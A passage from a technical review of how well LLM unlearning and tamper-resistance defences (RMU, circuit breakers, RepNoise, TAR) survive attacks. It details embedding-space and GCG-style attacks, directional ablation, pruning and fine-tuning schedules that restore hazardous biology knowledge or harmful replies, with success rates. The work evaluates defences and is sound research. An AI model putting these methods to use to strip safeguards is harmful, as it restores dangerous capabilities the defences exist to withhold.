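Here s is a harmful text and r is a harmless one. As in RMU's loss, h denotes the activations of the model being trained and h₀ those of the original model. During training, the weight a falls to half its initial value and the weight b rises from zero to that same value.

The second term is nearly the same as RMU's retain term, but the first is quite different. RMU pulls the activations on all hazardous text towards one fixed point, whereas rerouting only requires them to be at right angles to the original activations. Once they are, the first term is zero and stops changing the weights. Zou and colleagues also tried a loss like RMU's, with a fixed random vector as the target, but training failed to converge. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained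 small add-on matrices in every layer up to the twentieth, so their method changes deeper layers than RMU, which updates only three.

Dang and colleagues' argument that RMU's gradients vanish depends on its fixed target, and rerouting has no such target. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, the space at right angles to any given vector has 4,095, so the activations can satisfy the loss and still vary freely with the input. Training might make them constant anyway, but the loss does not require it.

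In an online forum discussion, one of RMU's authors wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning and suggested that "circuit breaking" might be a better description. Under that description, knowledge remaining in the weights would not count as a failure, as it would for an unlearning method, because a circuit breaker is meant to leave the knowledge there and interrupt its use. It fails only if an attacker can avoid the interruption.

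### The original attack and its re-evaluation

An embedding-space attack adds a few vectors to the embedded request and adjusts them directly. The vectors don't have to match any real token, so only someone who runs the model on their own computer can use the attack. Zou and colleagues gave it the same loss as GCG, which is lower when the model is more likely to open with an affirmative response. Unlike GCG, the attack relies on the gradient alone, so gradient masking should weaken it more.

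They tested it with other attacks on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a language model judges the replies. These are the proportions of requests for which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
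| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the last row suspicious. In other fields, attacks that can change a continuous input without limit should always succeed. They accepted that this might not hold for language models, but there is also a simpler reason to doubt the result. Every string of tokens has its own embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any vectors can do whatever an added string of the same length can do, and much more. If the attack still rarely succeeds, it most likely searched badly. On Mistral with circuit breakers, it did worse than PAIR, which uses no gradients. The comparison isn't exact because PAIR can rewrite the whole request, but the result was a hint that the embedding attack had missed inputs that would have worked.

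Schwinn and Geisler made three changes and tuned none of them:

- They replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent, which moves every number by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. They kept the learning rate.
- They started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of "x" tokens.
- They had the model write a reply after every five steps, 20 replies in all, and counted the attack as successful if the judge found any of them harmful.

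| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also judging 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

Counting the best of 20 replies also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If it mislabeled one in 20 harmless replies as harmful, a model that never wrote anything harmful would appear to fail on 64% of requests. When Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of 20 replies by hand, they found one such error, but the same request had also produced several replies that were harmful. Among 20 replies the judge had labeled harmless, three were harmful. The perfect score could therefore be slightly too high, but judging errors can't account for most of the rise. Someone with the weights can also read 20 replies and pick the best, so the measure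 reflects what an attacker could do.

The same attack reached a 100% success rate on three ordinary chat models. Circuit breakers therefore gave no measurable protection against it, but because every model failed, this test can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack harder.

### A weak search with usable gradients

The improved attack still followed the defended model's gradients and aimed for an affirmative opening. It didn't need a substitute model or a smooth approximation of a non-differentiable layer. If the gradients had been misleading, a different optimiser following them should have failed too. The first two changes alone raised the success rate by more than 40 percentage points on each model, as one would expect if the original search had been weak.

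The other two changes suggest that the objective was also part of the problem. With the old starting point, the models produced the target phrase correctly but then continued with a string of x's, so optimizing the objective did not produce an answer. The low success rates for prefilling are consistent with this. Judging replies during the search helps for a similar reason. The loss may keep falling after the search has produced its most harmful reply, and an attacker who checks only the final reply will miss it.

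Masking may still have played a part. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps when the gradient is smaller, but signed gradient descent does not, so switching to it would have fixed an attack whose gradients were tiny but pointed the right way. Goodfellow's broad definition of masking includes tiny gradients. The original attack had also worked well on both models before they had circuit breakers, so the defence did make the search harder. Schwinn and Geisler found the original attack very sensitive to its learning rate, but they did not measure the gradients or test the new optimiser without the new starting point. Their result shows that the robustness was overestimated, but it gives no clear sign that masking was the cause.

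A later attack on the same kind of model supports objective mismatch more directly. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's search over tokens but replaced the fixed target phrase. At each step, the new attack collects up to four replies, has a judge score how harmful they are, and changes the added string to make the more harmful ones more likely. Against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, this raised GCG's success rate from 2% to as much as 50%. They also show the failure that the new objective avoids. On Gemma, an ordinary chat model, standard GCG gave the target phrase a probability of over 60%, but the model then completed its reply harmlessly.

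The new objective affects both GCG's gradient and the forward passes that choose among candidates, so the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It does show that a search over real tokens can make progress against circuit breakers when it optimises a suitable objective. The same may be true of RMU, for which enhanced GCG also changed the objective. But scores from a judge of harmfulness would be of little help in attacking RMU at first, because gibberish scores close to zero whether the noise is strong or weak.

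### Embedding attacks on unlearned models

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) was the first paper to use embedding-space attacks to look for unlearned knowledge. The attacks targeted a Llama-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Without an attack, this model answered 3.6% of the paper's 55 questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The target phrases in the attack were affirmative openings that did not contain the answers. The best attack raised the score to 30.9%, or 17 questions, using a single set of vectors for all 55. Vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions reached at best 28.6% on the rest.

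The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that the recovery was nearly complete. The original model had one try at each question, whereas the attack counted as correct if the answer appeared in any of many replies, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. Without any attack, drawing 100 random replies per question from the unlearned model reached 27.8%. The embeddings added only about three percentage points to what repeated sampling alone could achieve.

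Using 20 adversarial vectors instead of one weakened the attack, lowering its best score from 30.9% to 25.5%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the extra vectors made it easier to force the target phrase without changing what the model wrote next.

They also attacked models that had unlearned part of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The unlearning used gradient ascent or a variant that also trains on the retain set. They scored replies from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. The attack raised the score from 0.26–0.28 to 0.49–0.54, and to 0.52 on questions it had not used. The score can also rise when a model gives a well-formed but false answer, and they say they did not check whether the attack caused more invented answers.

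None of these models had RMU's noise. Che and colleagues did test RMU, along with RepNoise and representation rerouting, using attacks that included an embedding attack. They limited the size of the embedding change and used the same change for every question. Of the eight methods they compared, rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Its WMDP biology score rose from 26% to only 28% under the best text attack, but to 66% under the best attack on activations or weights. Fine-tuning was especially effective in that second group, so we probably can't learn much about the embedding attack from these maximum scores.

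### When the input supplies the answer

An attack with no limit on its embedding vectors can put information into a model as well as extract it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, demonstrated this by optimising the vectors until a model produced an exact text. For TOFU answers, they needed an average of 2.95 vectors on a Llama-2 model trained on the answers, between 3.06 and 3.40 on models that had unlearned them, and 3.07 on a Llama-2 model never trained on them.

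The attack could even make a model output text that no model could have known. One vector was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. This is less surprising given the size of an embedding vector. A string of 150 characters chosen at random from the 94 used contains about 983 bits of information. A token from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so specifying the string would take at least 66 ordinary tokens. An embedding vector in the same model has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format.

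Success in an attack that optimises for the answers is therefore no evidence that the model retained the knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they did not optimise for the answers. The re-evaluation of circuit breakers was also less exposed, because its attack targeted an affirmative opening and the models were known to be capable of harmful replies.

The confound affects claims about erasure more than claims about gradients. If an attack can make a model output a random string, the gradients from the output to the input must be usable, whatever the model knows. One could therefore test RMU for masking by placing a hazardous question before the adversarial vectors, choosing a random string as the target, and comparing the RMU model with the original. If the attack failed on the RMU model, the result would be ambiguous, since the noise might prevent any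 input from producing the string. But if the loss fell equally fast on both models, that would be strong evidence against masking, and erasure could not affect the result because producing a random string requires no stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU, none of which injects noise.

### What held-out questions can rule out

Prefixes made of real tokens can carry information too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 100-token prefix from enhanced GCG can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix is therefore just long enough to hold the answers it seemed to recover from the RMU model, so its length alone can't rule out that the answers came from the prefix.

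The better argument is that the search used only six of the questions, so it had no access to the answers to the others. Even if Łucki and colleagues chose the best of their 24 prefixes by test score, that choice would add fewer than five bits of information. Held-out questions help because an attack can't supply a particular fact it never had access to.

It can still supply something more general, such as a tendency to choose the kind of option that is usually correct. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy then improved significantly on questions about the others, whom it could not have known about. They also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, and used it to optimise a prefix on seven questions. The prefix raised the score of the ordinary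 version of that model from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They interpret this as knowledge entering through the prompt. Seven questions can't contain the answers to the rest, so the prefix more likely improved the model's approach to the test or drew out knowledge it already had. A leak from the overfitted model is also conceivable. A prefix added 13.9 percentage points even on a model that had unlearned nothing. The gain on RMU was 24 points, so about ten would remain if the same effect added as much there, but this is only a rough estimate because the two models are so different.

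The score also depends on the answer format. With the enhanced GCG prefix, the model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write out its answers. The prefix may have helped mainly with picking letters, or the remaining noise may have disrupted the longer replies.

Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators set and disclose a limit on how much information an attack may add. As another control, evaluators could repeat the attack on a model that never learned the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that such models can still use hazardous information given in the prompt, so any improvement in their scores would show how much the attack contributed.

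## Removing the noise from inside the model

An attack on a model's input can fail because of its gradients, its objective or its search, even when the model still has the knowledge. Someone with the weights can avoid all three problems by changing the activations while the model runs, which requires no prompt search and no loss to minimise. If RMU only hides the knowledge under noise, removing the noise should bring back the correct answers. If training erased the knowledge, removing the noise should produce fluent answers that are no better than guesses.

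A successful intervention shows that the weights kept the knowledge, provided that the intervention did not supply the answers itself. A failure is less informative, because the intervention may simply have removed the wrong thing.

### Directional ablation

RMU pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards the same vector, so the noise should lie along one direction. To find it, the attacker runs the original and the unlearned model on a set of hazardous prompts and averages the difference between their activations at a given layer:

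d = average of (h − h₀), r = d / ‖d‖

Here h is the unlearned model's activation vector and h₀ the original's. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each prompt and leaves what the prompts share. While the unlearned model runs, the attacker then subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

In Zephyr-7B, a vector has 4,096 dimensions, so this removes one and leaves the other 4,095 as they were.

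An informal analysis posted online in 2024 tried this on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, with a single direction for each subject. The model became coherent again on hazardous questions, but its answers often differed from the original model's. Ablation recovered about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. The analysis therefore proposed that RMU has a shallow effect, which is the added noise, and a deeper effect that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even without the noise. For example, neurons that RMU retrained to write noise might no longer perform their original function.

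When Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for every layer, the deeper part almost disappeared. The biology score rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, a difference well within sampling error. The cybersecurity score rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, closing 93% of the gap to the original's 42.6%. The MMLU score barely changed, so the ablation had not simply made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

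| Directions removed from the RMU model | WMDP biology | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | – |
| One per layer, using the original model | 64.7% | All |
| Layer 7 only, using the original model | 56.7% | 78% |
| One per layer, RMU model alone, contrast with Wikipedia text | 52.5% | 66% |
| One per layer, RMU model alone, contrast with MMLU questions | 54.6% | 72% |

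Most of what the first analysis classified as deep was probably noise left behind because it removed only a single direction. RMU changes layers 5, 6 and 7 of Zephyr-7B (counting from zero), and removing one direction at each of these layers was enough for a full recovery. The choice of direction can matter a lot. When Łucki and colleagues used the direction along which the activations varied most, instead of the average difference, they recovered 53.7% with the chat template and 34.1% without it. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score cannot measure how much knowledge was missing.

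The last two rows of the table test whether the recovery depends on knowledge carried in by the original model's activations. Łucki and colleagues compared the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions with its own activations on harmless text, and still recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. They probably recovered less because this comparison is cruder. The difference between a biology question and a Wikipedia article includes ordinary features of biology questions, which the model needs, and MMLU accuracy also fell by three to five points.

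In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) repeated this test at a single layer. They removed a direction computed from the RMU model alone, and the model's biology score rose from 31.0% to 48.9% on held-out questions, with no loss on MMLU. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Even a direction taken from the original model would be unlikely to supply answers, because it is the same for every question and the projection can only delete information.

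### What ablation says about the gradients

The recovery also bears on the argument by Dang and colleagues that RMU's gradients vanish. If the activations on hazardous text are c·u plus a small error ε, as they assumed, projecting out u leaves only what ε contains. If ε were random, the later layers would have no information about the question, yet removing one direction at layer 7 was enough for a biology score of 56.7%. ε must therefore contain most of the information in the question.

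The activations at the steered layer thus still vary with the input, at least on WMDP questions. If the gradients of a target-string loss are nevertheless tiny, the later layers must be responsible. Normalisation is one likely cause. Zephyr-7B rescales the activations to a standard size before a layer uses them. If the noise is nine times as long as the rest of the activations and at right angles to it, rescaling leaves the rest at about 11% of its usual length and reduces its influence on the loss. Removing the noise restores the length. If this is right, the noise weakens the signal reaching an attacker but does not eliminate it, which fits the damping that Dang and colleagues measured just after the steered layer.

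### What the edited layers lost

RMU changes weights in only three layers, so it cannot have erased anything stored elsewhere, but it could still have destroyed knowledge in those three. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by putting single layers of the original model back into the RMU model. Before any layer was put back, the RMU model scored 30.3% on all 1,273 biology questions, against 65.0% for the original.

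| Original layer put back | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 63% |
| Layer 6 | 62% |
| Layer 7 | 47% |

With layer 5 restored, layers 6 and 7 still had their RMU weights, but the model scored only about two points below the original. The edits to those two layers can't have destroyed much that the model needed. Restoring layer 6 instead leads to the same conclusion about layers 5 and 7. Some facts might have had copies in both layer 5 and layer 6, but otherwise RMU can't have erased much knowledge. Restoring layer 7 helps less, presumably because layers 5 and 6 have already added noise by then. No single edited layer did any harm when Sharma and Trivedi put it into the original model, so the three seem to produce the noise together.

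In their main experiment, which they call activation stitching, Sharma and Trivedi replaced all of the RMU model's activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same question. Stitching after layer 5 raised the biology score to 63.2%. They then reordered the answer options, but only in the original model's copy of the question. The stitched model chose the letter that was correct in the reordered version 60.6% of the time and the one that was correct in the unaltered version only 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the answer came from the original model's activations.

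The test does not support a conclusion that strong. After a full stitch, the model gets the order of the options only from the activations it receives, so it would choose the same letter if it received just the question and computed the answer itself. The first five layers of the two models are also identical, so stitching after layer 5 is the same as restoring layer 5, which is consistent with their nearly equal scores. The original model supplies one layer of old weights, and the results for layer 6 suggest that the knowledge does not depend on that layer.

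Pruning, which deletes weights, gives similar evidence without using the original model's activations. Łucki and colleagues scored each weight by its importance for the forget set and for MMLU, then zeroed the weights that mattered only for the forget set. For RMU, these were 0.9% of all weights. Deleting them raised the biology score to 54.0% and the cybersecurity score to 41.8%, while MMLU stayed at 56.5% or above. Zeroing weights can't add facts to a model, so the pruned weights must have been suppressing knowledge stored elsewhere.

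### Why probes find nothing

Some evidence points the other way. Łucki and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to get an answer from that layer. The best layer answered 66.2% of the biology questions correctly in the original Zephyr-7B and 31.8% in the RMU model. Li and colleagues had found much the same by training linear probes.

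A probe can only find an answer that the model has already computed. In the original model, the logit lens first finds correct answers around layer 19. In the RMU model, the noise is present by layer 7 and prevents the layers in between from computing them. Ablation removes the noise early enough for those layers to compute the answers.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect weak probing results from RMU. The forget loss is the sum of two terms, up to a constant factor:

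average of ‖z − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + average of ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z is the activation vector at one token and z̄ is the average over all tokens. The first term on the right measures how far the average is from the target, and the second measures how much the tokens differ from one another. If the loss reaches zero, every token has the same activations, so they contain no information about the next word. The paper proves more generally that a standard measure of dependence between the activations and the next word cannot exceed a constant times this loss, though the bound is informative only when the loss is small. If the activations had all become identical, ablation would also have failed, because projecting out u would have left the same vector for every question. The public RMU model's activations are evidently far from identical.

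More sensitive probes do detect some information about the correct answer in the RMU model's activations. Sharma and Trivedi's probe for the correct letter scored 33% on the RMU model and 67% on the original, where guessing would score 25%. A second probe, which judged whether each option was correct, scored 48% on the RMU model and 63% on the original. If guessing would also score 25% here, as their description suggests, the RMU model's activations retain over half of the original's signal.

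Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a new output step at each layer to write complete answers. In one example, they recovered the correct year of an event from layer 28 of models unlearned with NPO and simNPO, although the models gave wrong years. They argue that multiple-choice probes had made RMU look more robust than it is. But they trained each output step on part of the forget set, and each step has about 131 million weights for a model like Llama-2-7B. Testing on held-out questions rules out simple memorisation, though related questions may share facts. Training the same output step on a model that never saw the material would show how much the step itself had learned.

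Patching activations in the opposite direction from stitching avoids this training. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, insert the unlearned model's activations into a model that still has the knowledge and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. They compare this drop with the drop caused by activations from a model that never saw the forgotten data, which gives a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (knowledge erased). In a check, a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had never seen half of the forgotten material scored 0.496. Across 60 models trained with or without the material, the score separated the two groups better than the logit lens did.

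For RMU, a high score on this measure would still be ambiguous. Noisy activations would probably disrupt the receiving model just as they disrupt the RMU model, which would raise the score even if the knowledge had not been erased. Removing the noise before inserting the activations would distinguish this disruption from erasure. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning by depth, from suppressed behaviour through weakened representations to true forgetting. Judged by probes, RMU weakens representations, while ablation suggests that it only suppresses behaviour.

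### NPO under the same treatment

Ablation was much less effective on NPO, so NPO may erase more knowledge. Łucki and colleagues found that ablation raised the NPO model's biology score only from 29.5% to 45.1%, and they interpreted NPO's general resistance as a sign of deep unlearning. For DPO, which only teaches a model to refuse, the score rose to 50.7%.

But neither NPO nor DPO trains the model to add one fixed vector, so there is no reason to expect their effects to lie along one direction per layer. The results also depended on how the ablation was done. NPO's biology score reached 49.4% when the direction came from the NPO model's own activations, higher than when the original model was also used to find it. In cybersecurity, ablating every layer reduced the NPO model's MMLU score to 25.6%, about chance, so the intervention had broken the model. Ablating layer 15 alone left MMLU at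 55.4% and raised the cybersecurity score slightly, to 35.0%. Low recovery under ablation is therefore weak evidence of erasure, and fine-tuning on harmless material later restored knowledge that ablation had not recovered.

### Variants that keep the original activations

*Beyond Forgetting* studies variants of RMU that make the relation between noise and knowledge clearer. Its main variant, representational addition, replaces RMU's target c·u with h₀ + c·v, so the model is trained to produce its original activations plus a fixed vector on hazardous text. The direction v can be random or correspond to a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The aim is to control how the model behaves when it fails to answer. *Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that these variants may be "superficial masking" and does not claim that they erase anything.

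The biology scores below are for Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.9% before unlearning:

| Test | Random vector | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 26.2% |
| Logit lens, last layer | 26.8% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 26.6% |
| Enhanced GCG | 30.1% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 41.4% |
| Pruning | 57.2% | 56.1% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Directional ablation | 62.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |

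The near-complete recovery under ablation follows from the training target, since removing v from h₀ + c·v leaves almost exactly the original activations. The logit lens again failed to detect the knowledge, although the models had kept almost all of it. This is probably the clearest demonstration that knowledge can remain in a model when a probe fails to find it.

Enhanced GCG recovered only 3.3 points with the random vector. To explain this, the paper cites a derivation by Dang and colleagues that assumes constant activations, but here the activations should vary as much as the original model's do.

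The attack's loss, the squared distance between the unlearned and original activations, could still be flat for another reason. If training reaches its target exactly, h − h₀ equals c·v on every hazardous text, so the distance never changes and the gradient is zero. If the software treats the original activations as constants, the gradient is instead 2c·v · ∂h₀/∂x. That gradient looks usable, but following it would favour tokens that move the original activations away from v without weakening the added vector.

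This would be a good candidate for masking, with two reservations. First, the attack also compared activations in layers 5 and 6, where training sets no target, so the loss it actually used may have been less flat. Second, nobody has found a prefix that works on the random-vector model. The same attack did recover 15.2 points on the refusal variant, so it had some effect against this kind of unlearning.

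### Knowledge that no prompt may reach

Ablation can show that the weights kept the knowledge, which must be true if gradient masking explains the robustness, but it can't show that any prompt would bring the knowledge out. For the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, enhanced GCG found such a prompt. For the random-vector variant, ablation rules out erasure as the main explanation, but the attack may have failed either because its gradients were uninformative or because no suitable prefix exists.

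Removing only part of the noise could help to show whether an attack fails because no working input exists or because the search lacks the signal to find one. Sharma and Trivedi ran a comparable test on refusals by mixing a base model's activations into those of its safety-tuned version. Refusal rates did not change until the base model's share passed one half, then fell steadily. If unlearned models respond the same way, an attack on the model with all its noise starts on a plateau. An evaluator could remove enough noise to reach the edge of the plateau, optimise a prefix there, and then restore the noise in small steps while continuing the search. A prefix that still worked with all the noise restored would show that a working input existed and that the original search had lacked the signal to find it.

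## Resistance to fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights can also train the model a little further and see whether the unlearned knowledge comes back. If this relearning attack fails, the knowledge may be gone, or gradient descent may have started from a bad point. It is harder to tell which than when a prompt attack fails, because training can also teach a model things it never knew.

### Masking in weight space

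By analogy with inputs, gradients are masked in weight space if small changes to the weights would restore the knowledge but gradient descent doesn't find them. A model with a single weight shows how a defender could arrange this. Suppose the weight w is 1, the attacker wants it to be 2, and the loss is ½(w − 2)². With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step moves w to 1.1, which is closer to 2.

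Suppose the defender releases the same model with w written as a product a·b, where a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. The model behaves exactly as before. But the gradient for b is a(ab − 2) = −1,000, so the same step moves b to about 100 and w to about 100,000. Training fails although the defender has removed nothing. A learning rate of one millionth would work here, but in a large model the same rate applies to all the weights, and most of them would hardly change. A better remedy is to multiply a and b together and train as usual.

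Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It magnifies some directions in a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay almost the same. The magnification sharpens the curvature of the loss, so training needs a smaller learning rate and more steps. On a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with ELM, ordinary fine-tuning raised the WMDP biology score above 60% at all five learning rates they tried. With SpecDef, training broke down at all five.

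They also prove that an informed attacker can undo defences of this type by adding layers, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. They therefore recommend SpecDef against accidental misuse but don't claim it would stop a motivated attacker.

The analogy with input gradients fails in one respect, because working weights always exist, whereas someone has to find a working prompt to prove that one exists. The original model's weights are one example, and enough training would teach hazardous biology even to a model that had never encountered it. A successful relearning attack therefore shows that the knowledge was still there only if the training data could not have supplied it. Otherwise, the attack needs a comparison with a model that never learned the material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* defines true forgetting by that comparison and concludes that none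 of the families of methods it reviewed achieves it.

Small gradients also matter less when an attack changes the model's weights. AdamW, the usual optimiser in these attacks, divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would barely slow the attack. Erratic or misleading gradients could still stop it.

### RMU and a handful of examples

RMU, intended for models with private weights, makes no claim to resist fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues reported that training on the whole forget set could bring the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues showed how little training it takes. They used ordinary fine-tuning on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and on their NPO and DPO models:

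| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The original model scored 64.4%. Ten ordinary biology texts from the retain set could not have taught the model the answers to the roughly 400 additional questions it got right, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered completely. NPO had therefore not erased the knowledge either, although the NPO model recovered more slowly.

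The RMU model recovered its unlearned knowledge faster than the models from the other two methods, even though the fine-tuning attack was not adaptive. This is strong evidence that RMU's gradients are not masked in weight space. The recovery was probably fast because RMU's noise comes from three layers and lies mostly along one direction in each, as directional ablation showed, so a small change to the weights can remove it.

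Even if fine-tuning reverses RMU, the model's input gradients may not be usable. Fine-tuning can remove the noise, whereas a prompt has to avoid triggering it. The weight gradients could therefore be informative even if the input gradients were nearly zero.

### RepNoise and shuffled data

RepNoise, unlike RMU, is meant to withstand fine-tuning. Its designers wrote that pushing the activations on harmful text towards noise removes information about harmful content, making that information hard to recover through training. They reported that a Llama-2-7B chat model with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

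Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the experiment with the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples differently in each of five runs. The original code always presented them in the same order. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 after the same training. When they replaced the original training code with a widely used library, the attack succeeded more consistently.

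None of these attacks was adaptive. A defence that fails when the examples are reordered depends on particular training runs going wrong, as one would expect from masking. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on just 100 harmless examples, which could not have contained the knowledge it had supposedly lost, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

The benchmark tests willingness to answer as well as knowledge, since an ordinary Llama-2 chat model also refuses such questions until someone fine-tunes it. The results are therefore clearer evidence against RepNoise's durability than against its ability to remove facts.

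### TAR and its first few training steps

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. The version for hazardous knowledge begins with a step much like RMU. A second stage then repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights to make that outcome less harmful. Following Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, one can write the objective as

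L(θ) = average over simulated attacks of R(attack(θ))

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and R for the harm measured afterwards. A further term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. The objective is low if the knowledge is gone, but it is equally low if the simulated attacks merely go wrong. Nothing in it favours the first outcome over the second.

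*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to prove robust in the paper's own red-teaming. According to the abstract, attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The tests included 28 attacks, but Qi and colleagues point out that all of them were fine-tuning with different settings, and 20 used the same biology data. The headline result was an average over the 28 attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. In the original paper, one type of attack, which trains a small add-on to the weights, largely broke the defence.

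Qi and colleagues reran three of the attacks on the public TAR version of Llama-3-8B, five times each with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original experiments were reproducible but had stopped too early.

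They then looked at why some runs failed. During the first few steps the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up, and they suspect that these large updates damaged the model. They designed an adaptive attack around this weakness, which began more gently and lowered the learning rate towards the end. The loss then fell smoothly, and the biology score reliably recovered most of the way. They changed the start and the end of training together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

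In a further run they used the same gentle start but trained only on the retain set, which covers what the model was supposed to remember. The biology score again largely recovered. TAR is the clearest published case of masking in weight space, because the knowledge was still there and ordinary gradient descent often failed to reach it, but fixing the optimisation was enough to recover it. TAR's exploding gradients closely resemble those that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers, although TAR's come from training rather than from the structure of the network.

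Other attacks confirm that TAR leaves much of the targeted capability in the model. Changing the prompt format raised an earlier TAR model's biology score from chance to above 45%. Kuo and colleagues weakened a version of TAR trained to refuse harmful requests by editing its weights without using gradients, though it resisted the attack much better than an ordinary model.

### How slowly a model relearns

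The learning rate alone can decide whether a defence appears to work. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with ten earlier methods and counted the steps until the WMDP biology score passed 60%, with a limit of about 510 steps. Each figure is an average over three runs:

| Model | Score before | Smallest learning rate | Second smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
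| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% at the limit | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% at the limit | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% at the limit | 66 steps | 46 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% at the limit | 126 steps | 66 steps |

TAR appears almost impossible to break at the smallest learning rate, but at each of the other four, fine-tuning broke it in at most 126 steps on average. Exploding gradients alone probably don't explain the resistance at the smallest rate, since smaller steps should have made early training more stable. TAR may also leave the model in a state that fine-tuning has to change more to undo the unlearning.

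RepNoise barely differs from RMU in this test except at the smallest learning rate, even though only RepNoise is meant to resist fine-tuning. These attacks were not adaptive either, since Rosati and colleagues used a standard optimiser and varied only the learning rate.

The ordinary model had unlearned nothing and still gained about 12 points, so the training must have taught it some biology or made it better at the test. Reaching 60% is therefore not simply a return to the starting point. A model from *Deep Ignorance*, trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material, also passed 60%. It took 126 steps at the largest rate, compared with 66 for TAR and 23 for RMU.

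The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the filtered model has a different architecture and started at 40.8%, so they don't establish that TAR is about halfway between a model that has the knowledge and one that never did. More importantly, relearning should be slow whether the knowledge was erased or masked. TAR relearns slowly, yet it recovers its knowledge from harmless text. A successful attack with uninformative data is therefore better evidence of what the weights contain than the speed of relearning.

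### Unlearning in the minor components

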